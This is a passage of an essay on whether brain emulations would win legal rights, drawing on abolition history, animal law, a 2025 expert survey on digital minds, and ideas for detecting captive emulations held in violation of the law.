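The law could count each copy's suffering in full without giving each copy a vote. A vote is a share of power over other people, and a thousand copies made yesterday from one file would bring almost no new interests or opinions to an election. Bostrom and Shulman say that beings with the same moral status may still need different treatment, for practical or other reasons. The law could therefore punish a torturer for every copy he hurt and still make those copies share a vote for their first few years.

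### Why protection from harm could come long before the vote

Voters would give up much less by banning the torture of copies than by sharing political power and public money with every new copy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) discusses negative rights for digital minds, meaning rights that forbid others to do certain things to them. A legislature that feared being outvoted by copies could grant such rights with little risk.

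Animals are a precedent for protecting a being without recognizing it as a legal person. Liebman notes that American states began banning cruelty to animals as early as 1821, but no American court has yet accepted that an animal is a legal person. Under the orthodox theory he describes, anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person. The rival "bundle" theory treats personhood as a cluster of separate rights, duties and powers, so a dog can have some rights without being a person.

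The choice of theory could matter in Utah, whose statute defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other legal person. Under the bundle theory, the state could ban cruelty to emulations without giving them personhood. Under the orthodox theory, a ban that gave emulations a legal right would violate the existing statute, which lawmakers would have to amend.

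Foreign residents are a closer comparison to emulations than animals are. Nobody may enslave them, and they can own property and go to court, but in most countries they cannot vote in national elections. Emulations could live for a long time with a similar status. But foreigners usually have a country to return to and a government that may complain if someone mistreats them. Emulations would depend on the goodwill of voters who competed with them for jobs, and those voters could withdraw their legal protection whenever it became expensive.

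A ban on cruelty would also leave most of virtual slavery in place. Liebman says early animal cruelty laws often existed to protect public morals and owners' property. Farmers could obey them and still own, sell and work their animals. A right to leave would meet far more resistance, because it would take a valuable asset from the owner.

Even a modest right does little good if nobody can bring a case to enforce it. In 2022 New York's highest court refused to order the release of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, whose lawyers had sought a writ of habeas corpus, the traditional remedy for unlawful imprisonment. Unlike Happy, Helen's emulation could tell the judges what it wanted, if it managed to reach a lawyer. A free copy could also testify about everything that happened to a captive one before the two separated.

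Rothblatt argued such a case at a mock trial in San Francisco in 2003, representing a fictional computer that had become conscious and was suing to stop its owner from disconnecting it. The jury, drawn from the audience, took the computer's side. The judge set the verdict aside because he doubted that a court could give a computer the right to sue without action by the legislature.

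## Would acceptance follow after a period of living with emulations?

Most people who expect emulations to gain rights think it would happen gradually, with the law changing after the public got used to emulations. Sandberg made a forecast of this kind in his 2014 paper on the ethics of brain emulation. He wrote that if emulations show human-like behaviour and not just human-like neuroscience, "legal personhood is likely to eventually follow" (quoted in *Will killing robots be unethical in the future?*, 2014).

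This is a cautious forecast. It could come true even if emulations first spent fifty years as property, and legal personhood need not include the right to leave an owner's machine. Sandberg also thought emulations would need special protection from anyone with access to their files. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Sandberg's proposal for strict privacy rules and for emulations to own their hardware or have legal protection for it, because it is in a sense their body.

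Human-like behaviour would lead to legal personhood only if somebody wanted the change and could bring it about. The most likely candidates are the volunteers, their families, voters who hope to be scanned one day, and the emulations themselves.

### The first volunteers

Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that the first people emulated would be volunteers. The first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either see emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or have to be killed against their will, which would be murder. He expects the volunteers to count on the existing ban on slavery.

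If this argument is right, at least some emulations would start out in good conditions. A company that wanted to scan a leading lawyer would have to convince her that she would wake up to a life worth having. She could demand a share of the profits and a limit on the number of copies. Chomanski suggests that before the scan, people could also sign contracts with agencies that would protect them afterwards.

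But some people would agree to a scan without expecting good treatment. Live Science compares destructive scanning to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success, and a patient with a month to live might accept poor odds. Someone who agreed with Caplan that emulations feel nothing might leave an emulation of himself to his family as a talking memoir, and wouldn't mind who owned it. Other people might never face the choice. Thousands have donated their brains to research, and a few have paid for preservation after death. If technicians ever managed to scan those brains, the donors' signed forms might not cover how to treat an emulation.

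The volunteers would also lose their bargaining power quickly. While a company still needs new brains, it has a good reason to keep its promises, because it would struggle to recruit more people if it broke them. But if copies of a small number of people can fill most jobs, as Hanson expects, the company will soon have all the files it needs.

A scanning company's promises may not bind whoever holds the files later. The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in 2025, and its data on about 15 million customers was sold with the rest of the business. The buyer, a non-profit led by the company's founder, promised to keep the existing privacy policy, but a bankrupt scanning company might find a less scrupulous buyer. The volunteer was presumably hopeful on the day of the scan, so every copy started from the original file would wake up hopeful, however badly the owner had treated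 earlier copies.

### Families, friends and future emulations

Helen's daughter might be the first person to treat Helen's emulation as a human being, because it would tell her mother's jokes and ask about the grandchildren. Participants in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, listed emotional attachment among the reasons people might come to believe in digital minds. Families would also have a reason to campaign for rights, since a law that treated emulations as property would let a company delete somebody they loved.

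Psychologists have some evidence that contact of this kind changes attitudes. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp's *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006) combined 515 studies and found that people who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it, although the average correlation was only about -0.2. The effect was larger when the groups met under favourable conditions, such as equal status and shared goals.

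Helen's daughter meets the emulation on roughly equal terms. A client who pays for ten minutes with one of Ruth's copies doesn't, and the technician who resets the copy each evening certainly doesn't. The emulations people got to know as equals would therefore mostly be those already living well. The public might come to regard Helen's emulation as a person and still think of anonymous copies in a data centre as equipment.

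A society can accept many former slaves as free people and still keep slavery, as Brazil did. Brazilian owners freed slaves fairly often, and by 1872 free people of African descent outnumbered slaves by more than two to one, but slavery continued until 1888.

The earliest emulations might also be hard to get to know. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations, which people would have a duty to look after. He told Gizmodo that some emulations might have rights but be unable to express their wishes. His paper also quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who warned in 2003 that the first conscious machines might suffer from severe mental deficits and have "no political lobby". Some people might pity a confused emulation that screamed, but its makers could call the screaming a software fault.

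Voters who hoped to become emulations would have a more selfish reason to support rights. If scanning became a common way to survive a fatal illness, many older people would want protection in place before their turn came. A participant in *Futures with Digital Minds* noted that the distinction between digital and human rights might matter less if most humans became digital minds. Slaves and farm animals have not had this advantage, because the people who benefited from exploiting them did not expect to end up in their position.

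However, these voters would mainly want protection for one continuation of each person. A law could protect the first emulation made from each citizen and leave all further copies to whoever owned the file. There may also be few such voters at first, because opposition to uploading is common now.

### Could emulations bargain for their freedom?

Emulations that kept their wages could pay lawyers and campaigners. If they ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 19 years to prepare their case during one week of talks. If they ran a country's banks and power grid, they could also threaten to strike.

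Captives would find it much harder to use these advantages. An owner could pause strikers and replace them with copies saved before the dispute began. If captives could not talk to each other, a million of them would have no more bargaining power than one. Speed would not help much either, since the owner could slow them down, and legislators would still read their petitions at human speed.

The most powerful captives would be the top overseers, whose loyalty the owners would need. But the overseers might not use their power to free anyone else. The Mamluks, slave soldiers who seized power in Egypt in 1250, ruled for more than 250 years and replenished their army by buying more boys as slaves.

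Chomanski proposes a more hopeful approach based on competition. Emulations that earned an income would pay for protection, so firms would compete to provide it. These firms would look for mistreated emulations because each was a possible customer. Countries could also compete by offering citizenship in return for taxes. Chomanski prefers this to relying on officials, who may be selfish or badly informed, or on voters, who may not care enough to check whether emulations are safe.

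Competition would work well for emulations that could already leave, but it would do little for captives unless the law first gave them the right to earn money and sign contracts. Poverty would also limit free emulations. One that earned a tenth of a cent an hour above its running cost would have less than $9 a year to spend on protection, although a million copies could pool nearly $9 million. Copies of the same person might cooperate well, since they would start with the same loyalties.

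### Silence, money and fear

Owners would have good reason to stop emulations from asking for rights. Participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* expected companies to have a similar incentive with conscious AI, because claims of suffering would attract regulators and bad publicity. The median estimate was that, ten years after the first digital mind appeared, 11.5% would systematically deny having experiences. The mean was 23% because a few participants expected denials to be much more common.

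These figures come from questions about AI systems that companies train. An emulation would remember being human, so its owner would find it harder to make it deny having feelings, and in some jobs wouldn't want to. A widow who paid for an emulation of her husband would notice if he no longer minded being someone's property, because that would be so unlike him. To provide tax advice, however, the owner could emulate somebody who seldom complained, let her talk only about tax, and filter out any requests for help. Clients might reasonably think she was content, because she would be pleasant and never mention freedom.

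But even a little defiance could start a public argument. *Futures with Digital Minds* asked how likely it was that, ten years after the first digital mind, at least 10,000 of them would consistently make certain claims without prompting. The median answers were 88% for claims to have good or bad experiences, 80% for claims to deserve legal protection from harm and 70% for claims to deserve civil rights. Since copying could turn one claimant into 10,000, these figures are a better guide to whether people would hear such demands than to how many digital minds would share them.

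Owners could then spend some of their profits on lobbying. By the earlier figures, a captive that worked around the clock while emulations were scarce would earn its owner about $337,000 a year more than hiring free workers would. After mass copying, the gain would be at most about $400 a year. Owners would therefore have the strongest motive to resist in the early years, when the public was still deciding what emulations were.

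Many people would also be afraid. The press release *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes Sandberg's remark that emulations "could be a massively disruptive force". Emulations could threaten people without being hostile. If they outnumbered biological humans and could vote, they might prefer to spend public money on computers rather than hospitals. Someone who believed that emulations were persons and felt sorry for them could still oppose their freedom out of this fear.

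The numbers and speed that would give emulations bargaining power would also make them frightening, which makes it harder to campaign for their rights. Campaigners might win more support by putting off the question of votes, but some opponents would still suspect, perhaps correctly, that free emulations would gain power.

### What specialists expected in 2025

*Futures with Digital Minds* is the closest thing to a test of Sandberg's forecast among specialists. Caviola and Saad questioned 67 people in February and March 2025. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, seven professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. They considered the world ten years after the creation of the first digital mind, and "citizens" meant biological adults in countries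 where digital minds existed. Only 50 or 51 of the 67 answered each of these questions:

| Ten years after the first digital mind | Median | Mean | Spread of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citizens who believe digital minds exist | 60% | 62.5% | 27.5 points |
| Share who favour basic protection from harm | 50% | 51.7% | 33.5 points |
| Share who favour civil rights such as self-ownership | 30% | 32.3% | 25 points |
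| Chance that the issue has become one of the five most contentious in US politics | 37.5% | 43.5% | 58.8 points |

The median participant expected most people to accept that digital minds exist, but fewer than a third of people to support their freedom. Only 10% of participants thought a majority would favour civil rights within the ten years. They disagreed most about whether the issue would become politically important. Sandberg could still be right, since he set no deadline, but the answers are evidence against a quick adjustment.

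It is uncertain how far they apply to emulations. Caviola and Saad asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. Participants gave a median probability of 88% that brain simulations could in principle have experiences, higher than for any other kind of computer system. But they gave a median probability of only 15% that the first digital mind would be a brain simulation. Most of them were probably thinking of something more like a chatbot than like Helen.

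An emulation's memories and family might win it more support than a chatbot would get. But the report also describes an experiment in which Ali Ladak and Caviola asked people to imagine that all relevant experts considered certain very human-like systems, including emulations, definitely conscious. Most respondents still doubted that the systems would have experiences to any significant degree. If that attitude lasted, even complete agreement among scientists would not be enough to persuade the public. However, the respondents had only imagined emulations, so the experiment doesn't show how years of contact with them would affect attitudes.

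Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously. Such people may be better informed, or they may expect the public to come to share their view. The participants did, however, expect a typical citizen to underestimate how much digital minds could benefit or suffer in total. Their median answer was 2 on a scale where 1 meant a strong underestimate and 4 meant a roughly accurate estimate.

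### Did Britain abolish slavery against its own interests?

The abolition of slavery is an encouraging precedent for emulations if moral arguments defeated a profitable industry. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain's campaigners succeeded because economic interests had moved in their favour. He thought slavery had helped finance Britain's industrial growth, but that the Caribbean sugar colonies were in decline by the time Parliament acted. By then, he argued, manufacturers no longer needed the planters and disliked the laws that protected their sugar from competition.

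Seymour Drescher rejected this account in *Econocide* (1977). He used trade figures to argue that the slave colonies were at least as valuable to Britain when it banned the slave trade in 1807 as they had been decades earlier. Serious decline came afterwards, and abolition helped to cause it. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape add to the case in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimating that Britain's sixty-year effort to suppress the Atlantic slave trade cost nearly 2% of its national income a year. Drescher has the better evidence on timing, although historians still argue about how much economic change helped the campaigners.

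Either account gives some hope that emulations would be freed. If Williams was right, owners might stop resisting emancipation once mass copying had made captives hardly more profitable than free workers. Drescher's account suggests that a determined public could free them even while slavery was still very profitable. Many British families were determined enough to give up sugar grown by slaves, and about 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792.

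When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it also paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and gave the slaves nothing. It made most of the freed slaves keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. A government that wanted to free emulations might have to make a similar bargain with their owners, which would cost far more per emulation in the early years than after mass copying.

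The British case gives much less support to the idea that people accept those they live with. Most British campaigners had never lived among slaves. The planters of Jamaica and South Carolina saw slaves every day, depended on them and often had children with them, yet they defended slavery until it was abolished. Living with emulations might make their owners more attached to owning them. Pressure for change would have to come from people who knew enough about emulations to care but did not profit much from them.

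The abolitionists' best-known image showed a kneeling slave above the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" They could expect most of their fellow Christians to answer yes, at least in principle. Many people would dispute that answer if an emulation asked the question.

Fear of revolt sometimes hastened abolition and sometimes delayed it. Slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rebelled in 1791, and France abolished slavery three years later. But the revolt and the war with revolutionary France alarmed the British, and their abolition campaign stalled for more than a decade. In 1831 a large revolt in Jamaica helped convince Parliament that keeping slavery was more dangerous than ending it. Governments can also take freedom back, as France did when Napoleon restored slavery in 1802. It lasted in France's remaining colonies until 1848.

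William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), argues that abolition was far from inevitable. He emphasises the role of a small number of activists, many of them Quakers, whose ideas spread in unusually favourable circumstances. The Netherlands was rich, Protestant and commercial, like Britain, but it never developed a comparable mass movement and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. If MacAskill is right, the end of human slavery does not show that societies always recognise the people they have wronged, so the word "eventually" in Sandberg's forecast needs a better defence.

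Nearly every government now condemns slavery, so activists for emulations would only have to extend an existing rule instead of persuading people to adopt a new one, as abolitionists had to in 1787. That would make the activists' task easier even if the original abolition was a matter of luck. But owners could sincerely condemn slavery and still insist that it has nothing to do with software.

### Caring about animals and eating them

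Farm animals are a less encouraging precedent, because most people accept that they can suffer but eat them anyway. In a 2017 poll by the Sentience Institute, 47% of American adults said they supported a ban on slaughterhouses, though about 95% of Americans eat meat. In *What will society think about AI consciousness?* (2025), Caviola, Jeff Sebo and Jonathan Birch warn that psychological, social and economic pressures shape people's views of animal minds and could shape their views of AI in the same way. People who come to believe that a machine is conscious may therefore go on using it much as before.

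Using animals also seems to change what people believe about them. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Brock Bastian and colleagues found that meat eaters credited a cow or a sheep with fewer mental capacities after reading that it would be killed for food than after reading that it would live in a field. If people react similarly to emulations, those who relied on cheap emulated labour would find it easier to believe that emulations feel nothing. Acceptance could then become less likely as emulations spread through the economy, even as the public became more familiar with them.

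Some participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* expected greater wealth to make people more generous to digital minds. Wealth has had mixed results for animals. Rich countries have passed many of the laws against cruel farming, but people have also bought more meat as they grew richer. The world now produces about five times as much meat as in 1961, while its population is less than three times as large.

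Animal welfare law has often left out the animals that people profit from most. Chomanski points out that the main American law excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most. He also cites scholars who think officials enforce the law too weakly. A legislature could likewise protect emulations that live with families but not those that work in data centres.

However, people sometimes vote against cruelty in the production of things they buy. In 2018, 63% of Californian voters supported a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, even though most of them presumably bought such food. But they did not vote to end farming, and voters might likewise limit cruelty to emulations while still allowing people to own them.

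Unlike farm animals, emulations could speak for themselves. They could describe what owners did to them, write books and appear in court, as former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Frederick Douglass did for the abolitionists. Abolition is therefore the better precedent for emulations that can reach the public, but farm animals are for those that nobody hears from, particularly if millions of ordinary people save money by using their work.

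Acceptance would also depend on how much people had to give up to end captive labour. If free emulations or ordinary AI could do the same work at nearly the same price, customers would hardly notice a ban, whereas people who give up meat have to change what they eat every day.

### What a delay would cost

Even if acceptance came in the end, a transition that seemed short to humans could be extremely long for emulations. Suppose that society took ten years to free them, and that a million captives ran at 1,000 times human speed throughout:

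*10 years × 1,000 = 10,000 subjective years for each emulation*

*10,000 subjective years × 1,000,000 emulations = 10 billion person-years*

For comparison, the British campaign against slavery lasted 51 years, from the founding of its main society in 1787 to the end of apprenticeship in 1838. If Britain's colonies held about 800,000 slaves throughout, that comes to about 41 million person-years of slavery. The ten-year delay for emulations would involve nearly 250 times as many.

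An owner would probably restart each captive from a saved file long before it had lived 10,000 years, so the total would consist of a huge number of shorter lives. The total also depends heavily on speed, since at normal human speed the same million captives would live through only 10 million person-years. If hardware cost $1 for each subjective hour, running a million emulations at 1,000 times normal speed would cost almost $9 trillion a year, so the example makes sense only if computing becomes much cheaper or emulations do a large part of the world's work. At one cent an hour, the cost would be about $88 billion a year.

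Assuming a million captives from the start is also unrealistic. If their number doubled every year and reached a million only in the tenth, the total would be about 2 billion person-years, half of them in the last year. Each further year of delay would double the total, so freeing emulations one year earlier would do as much good as preventing all the slavery of the years before.

Human institutions would seem very slow to a fast emulation. If a captive emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human asked for help and had to wait eight hours for an office to open, the wait would feel like 11 months. A two-year court case would feel like 2,000 years. Judges could reduce the harm by ordering owners to pause or slow the emulations in a case until it was decided. A legislature could limit the speed of all emulations without recognised rights, which would protect them without requiring anyone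 to agree about consciousness. Owners would object, since speed is much of what they would be paying for.

Another way to avoid the harm would be to create no digital minds until society was ready for them. *Futures with Digital Minds* asked participants whether a moratorium until 2040 would be good or bad, leaving aside whether it could work. The median answer was 5 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), and only eight of 65 participants thought it would be bad. Supporters said it would give society time to improve the science and build suitable institutions. Critics said it would prevent people from learning through small early experiments, and that digital minds might later arrive suddenly and in much larger numbers because computers would have improved by then.

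The critics' objection matters especially for emulations because the optimistic forecast depends on people getting to know them. A complete ban would prevent slavery while it lasted, but it would also keep people from getting used to emulations. A limit on numbers and speed would be a compromise. If a country allowed only a hundred emulations, all running at normal speed, they would live at most a thousand person-years without rights during ten years of public argument about their status, and people could meet them in the meantime.

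## Could virtual slavery continue where it is illegal?

Suppose California has recognised Helen's emulation as a person and punishes anyone who holds an emulation captive. The emulation rents its own hardware and can change hosts when it likes. One night a thief copies its file, and the copy wakes up on someone else's machine. The original goes to work as usual the next morning, unaware that the copy exists.

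### A kidnapping with nobody missing

When a person disappears, their family or employer usually raises the alarm. Nobody would raise it for the stolen copy, because the Helen they know is still there. The copy could not leave or send a message unless the thief allowed it, and if it refused to work, the thief could reset it to its state on the night of the theft.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most emulations to fear "mind-theft" of this kind, because it could lead to slavery, torture and exposed secrets. Subsistence wages would leave little profit for thieves who want cheap labour, unless wage floors or limits on copying restored that profit. But low wages would not discourage a business rival who wants to question a copy of a chief executive, or a stalker who wants a particular woman. The crime could also be over before anyone noticed, since a copy running at 1,000 times human speed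 would live through about five and a half years in a weekend.

*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a piece of fiction in which an emulation sets out the terms on which it will work, warns that anyone who ran a secret copy would eventually have to delete it to keep the secret. If slavery carried the same sentence as murder, a captor who feared discovery would have little to lose by deleting the victim. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by giving shorter sentences to captors who handed over their captives intact.

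Some captors would keep the evidence, however. A captor who wanted skilled workers would have to save copies of them as they learned, and Hanson thinks emulations could afford to store an archive copy every five minutes of their own time. If the police seized such an archive, they could restart a captive from the middle of its captivity and ask what had happened while its memory was still fresh.

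### Could anyone keep the files safe?

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the danger depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if computer owners can keep control of their processing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal. They are writing about global catastrophe, but poor security would also make it easier to kidnap an emulation, since a kidnapper needs a stolen file and a machine to run it on.

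They tentatively favour developing emulation through open research and free software, because they see some reasons to think computers can be made secure. If insecurity turns out to be deep and unavoidable, they say, openness may be the more dangerous policy. Only the software that runs emulations would need to be open, so Helen could keep her own file private while experts around the world looked for flaws in the program.

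Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while processors are slow, because its effects would be more gradual. Slow hardware would also hinder kidnappers. If Helen's file filled the 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes estimated earlier, sending it at 10 gigabits a second would take 12 to 24 days. Only a large company or a government could then run it. Better compression and cheaper chips would gradually remove both obstacles.

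After that, a single leak could be enough. In early 2023 Meta began sharing LLaMA, a language model, with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it publicly online. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but it could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded. Helen's host would presumably guard her file more closely than Meta guarded a model it was sending to outsiders, but if her file leaked even once, the host would be no more able to retrieve the copies than Meta was.

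The short story "Lena" (2021), by the British writer and programmer Sam Hughes (qntm), takes the form of an encyclopaedia article about the first usable scan of a human brain. At first, nobody may copy the scan without the permission of its subject, Miguel Acevedo. People share it anyway, and when he tries to stop them, the courts rule that he has no right to control it. The article explains in flat technical language which jobs suit the copies, how to make them cooperate and how soon they wear out. The title refers to a photograph from *Playboy* that engineers copied for decades as a standard test image.

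The story is fiction, so it is not evidence of what would happen. Its author doesn't offer it as a forecast either. A MetaFilter discussion, *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), links to his later essay, which says that "Lena" isn't about uploading. But the order of events is plausible. Unauthorised copying spreads while Acevedo's permission still has some legal force, and he loses legal protection afterwards. Even if the courts in the story had ruled in his favour, they could not have recalled the copies.

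### Forced labour today

No country's law now allows one person to own another. Mauritania was the last to abolish slavery, in 1981. Yet 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021, according to *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, a study by the United Nations' labour agency and its partners. That is about one person in 280, close to Hanson's figure of 0.3%. Another 22 million were in forced marriages.

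Researchers reached such figures by asking people in dozens of countries about their own work and that of close relatives, then extrapolating to countries without surveys. They relied on trafficking victims' case records for sexual exploitation, because people rarely report it to an interviewer. The combined total for forced labour and forced marriage was 10 million higher than in 2016, but part of the rise could come from differences in the data.

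The ILO's *Profits and poverty* (2024) estimates that forced labour in the private economy generates $236 billion in illegal profits a year, or nearly $10,000 per victim, up 37% in total since 2014. Profit here means the wages that exploiters keep from their victims, so the estimate depends on assumptions about what victims would otherwise have earned. Statista describes the estimate as low because it leaves out recruitment fees and unpaid taxes. It also leaves out labour that governments impose. Profits are highest in Europe and Central Asia, at $84 billion, according to ICSF, an organisation that supports fishing communities. Forced labour therefore also persists in places that can afford policing.

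A ban on enslaving emulations would therefore probably not end the practice, even if every country adopted one. But human slavery was far more common in places such as South Carolina when courts and police supported the owners than it is today, when traffickers have to hide from them. Removing that support would also make a great difference to emulations.

The comparison is less reassuring about how many captors would escape detection. Human captives fall ill, meet neighbours and sometimes escape. The surveys depend on this, because interviewers can learn about forced labour only when they can reach the victims or their relatives. A captive emulation has no household for an interviewer to visit. If its captor deleted it, no survey would ever count it, and governments might not know whether there were a hundred captives or a hundred million.

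Traffickers also have to find and control their victims one at a time, while a thief with one file could start as many copies as the hardware allowed. The copies would be cheap to start but expensive to run in large numbers. At $1 an hour each, ten captives would cost $87,600 a year, an ordinary bill for a data centre customer. A million would cost nearly $9 billion, and somebody would notice a secret operation of that size unless a government was protecting it. The hardest captives to find would probably be small groups held for especially valuable or cruel purposes. Mass slavery would be more likely to happen openly, in a country that allowed it.

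### Moving to a country with weaker law

If a country passed a law freeing emulations, an owner there could send the files abroad before it took effect and sell the captives' work back over the internet. Chomanski hoped that countries would compete to attract emulations by treating them well. That could help emulations that choose where to live, but a captive's owner would make the choice for it and would look for cheap electricity and officials who don't ask questions. A poor country might gain a good deal of tax revenue by hosting captive emulations.

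To suppress the Atlantic slave trade, Britain signed treaties that let its navy search other countries' ships. The United States refused to grant a full right of search until 1862, so slave traders from several nations sailed under the American flag. A treaty against enslaving emulations could fail in the same way if a single country with enough computers stayed out.

Countries that signed could refuse to buy the work. Since 2022 American law has presumed that goods from the Chinese region of Xinjiang are made with forced labour, and importers must prove otherwise. A similar rule could make companies show who or what produced the services they buy from abroad. It would be harder to enforce. Laboratories can sometimes trace cotton to the region where it grew, but nothing in a piece of tax advice shows where its author was running. Ordinary AI can also write tax advice, so a captor could tell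 customers that no emulation was involved.

The supply of chips may be a better target. Only a few companies make the most advanced processors, so governments could restrict sales to countries that refuse to admit inspectors. These restrictions would become less effective as more countries learned to make good chips, or as older chips became good enough to run emulations.

### Protecting an emulation from its host

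In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Holden Karnofsky imagines a fairly optimistic future in which emulations have full legal rights even though a private company owns the server they run on. Each emulation starts with a prepaid contract to keep it running until at least 100 years after the birth of the person it was copied from. It must know that it is an emulation and how to contact key people. The company cannot significantly change its surroundings without its consent, and must stop running it if it asks. Karnofsky contrasts this with a world where whoever owns a server may run anything on it, and people force copies to work or publish them for others to abuse.

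These rules would do a lot to protect emulations whose hosts obeyed the law, but a thief would ignore them. To guard against theft, engineers could build chips that ran an emulation only with its permission and never released its file. Everyone would have to trust the manufacturer, though, and if a readable copy leaked, a thief could run it on ordinary hardware.

Encryption might protect the file wherever it went. In principle, a host can run an encrypted program without being able to read or edit it. Known methods are so slow that an emulation might need centuries to experience one second, though they could improve. Even perfect encryption would not stop a captor from restarting Helen from the same saved moment thousands of times, trying a different threat or lie each time until one worked.

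Preventing that would require a trusted device outside the captor's control, which recorded each step of Helen's life and blocked any step from running twice. But then her backups would not run either, so a host that deleted her latest version, even by accident, would kill her. She could reduce that risk by letting a group of friends unlock an old backup in an emergency, but a captor might deceive or bribe them.

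A right to regular contact with the outside world needs less new technology. The emulation in *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* refuses to cooperate with anyone who won't let it communicate, so a captor who cuts it off gets no work. That would deter a captor who wanted willing help, but perhaps not one prepared to inflict pain. A captor could also fake the contact, since everything a captive sees and hears comes through the captor's machine.

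A captive emulation might not trust even a genuine rescuer. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations they cannot tell from reality, and thinks that those in unusual situations would behave loyally because they suspected a test. A captive who met a real inspector for the first time would be in a very unusual situation, so she might decide that her owner was testing her and praise him.

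### Finding captives without reading everyone's mind

Lawmakers could require every running copy of an emulation to be registered. Thieves would not register their captives, but police who found an unregistered emulation could prove a crime without showing how its holder had treated it. Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of their copying anyway. However, a hostile government could use the register to find where every registered emulation was running.

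The law could also make companies that rent out computers liable for captives on their machines, much as banks must check their customers and report suspicious payments. If it punished only hosts that knew about the captives, hosts would have a reason to offer strong encryption and avoid checking what their customers run. But if it also punished hosts that had taken care to avoid running captives, many would refuse to run any emulations, and free ones would struggle to find a host.

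Inspectors could check large data centres by comparing the number of chips with records of what they were doing. This would not intrude on anyone's thoughts, but an owner could falsify the records, for example by listing captive emulations as a weather model. To be certain, inspectors would have to examine the computers' memory, which would include the emulations' minds. That could violate a right to privacy, which io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* includes in a list of proposed rights for emulations and defines as the right to conceal one's own mental states.

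Hanson suggests that an emulated police officer could carry out a search by sending in a copy that would examine everything, report only violations of the law and then end. This would protect privacy far better than an ordinary search, provided the machine deleted the copy and let no other information out. But a suspect could hardly challenge the findings of a witness who no longer existed. An agency able to open every emulation's file could also copy it, so a criminal or dictator who gained control of the agency would have the whole population's files.

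Private interviews would be less intrusive, since an inspector could ask each emulation whether it wanted to leave. But an owner could start a fresh copy just before the visit, and it would truthfully say that nobody had mistreated it. Inspectors would need a record of every reset to judge whether that answer was informative.

The best compromise is probably to conduct interviews and routinely check hardware, resets and copying at large hosts, but to read an emulation's memory only with its consent or a warrant based on specific evidence. These checks would miss captives on small private machines, which would matter little as long as a human emulation needed thousands of processors. If one could eventually run on a home computer, catching every captor would require searching every home computer. Free emulations would then lose the most privacy, because their entire minds would be on the machines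 the police were searching.
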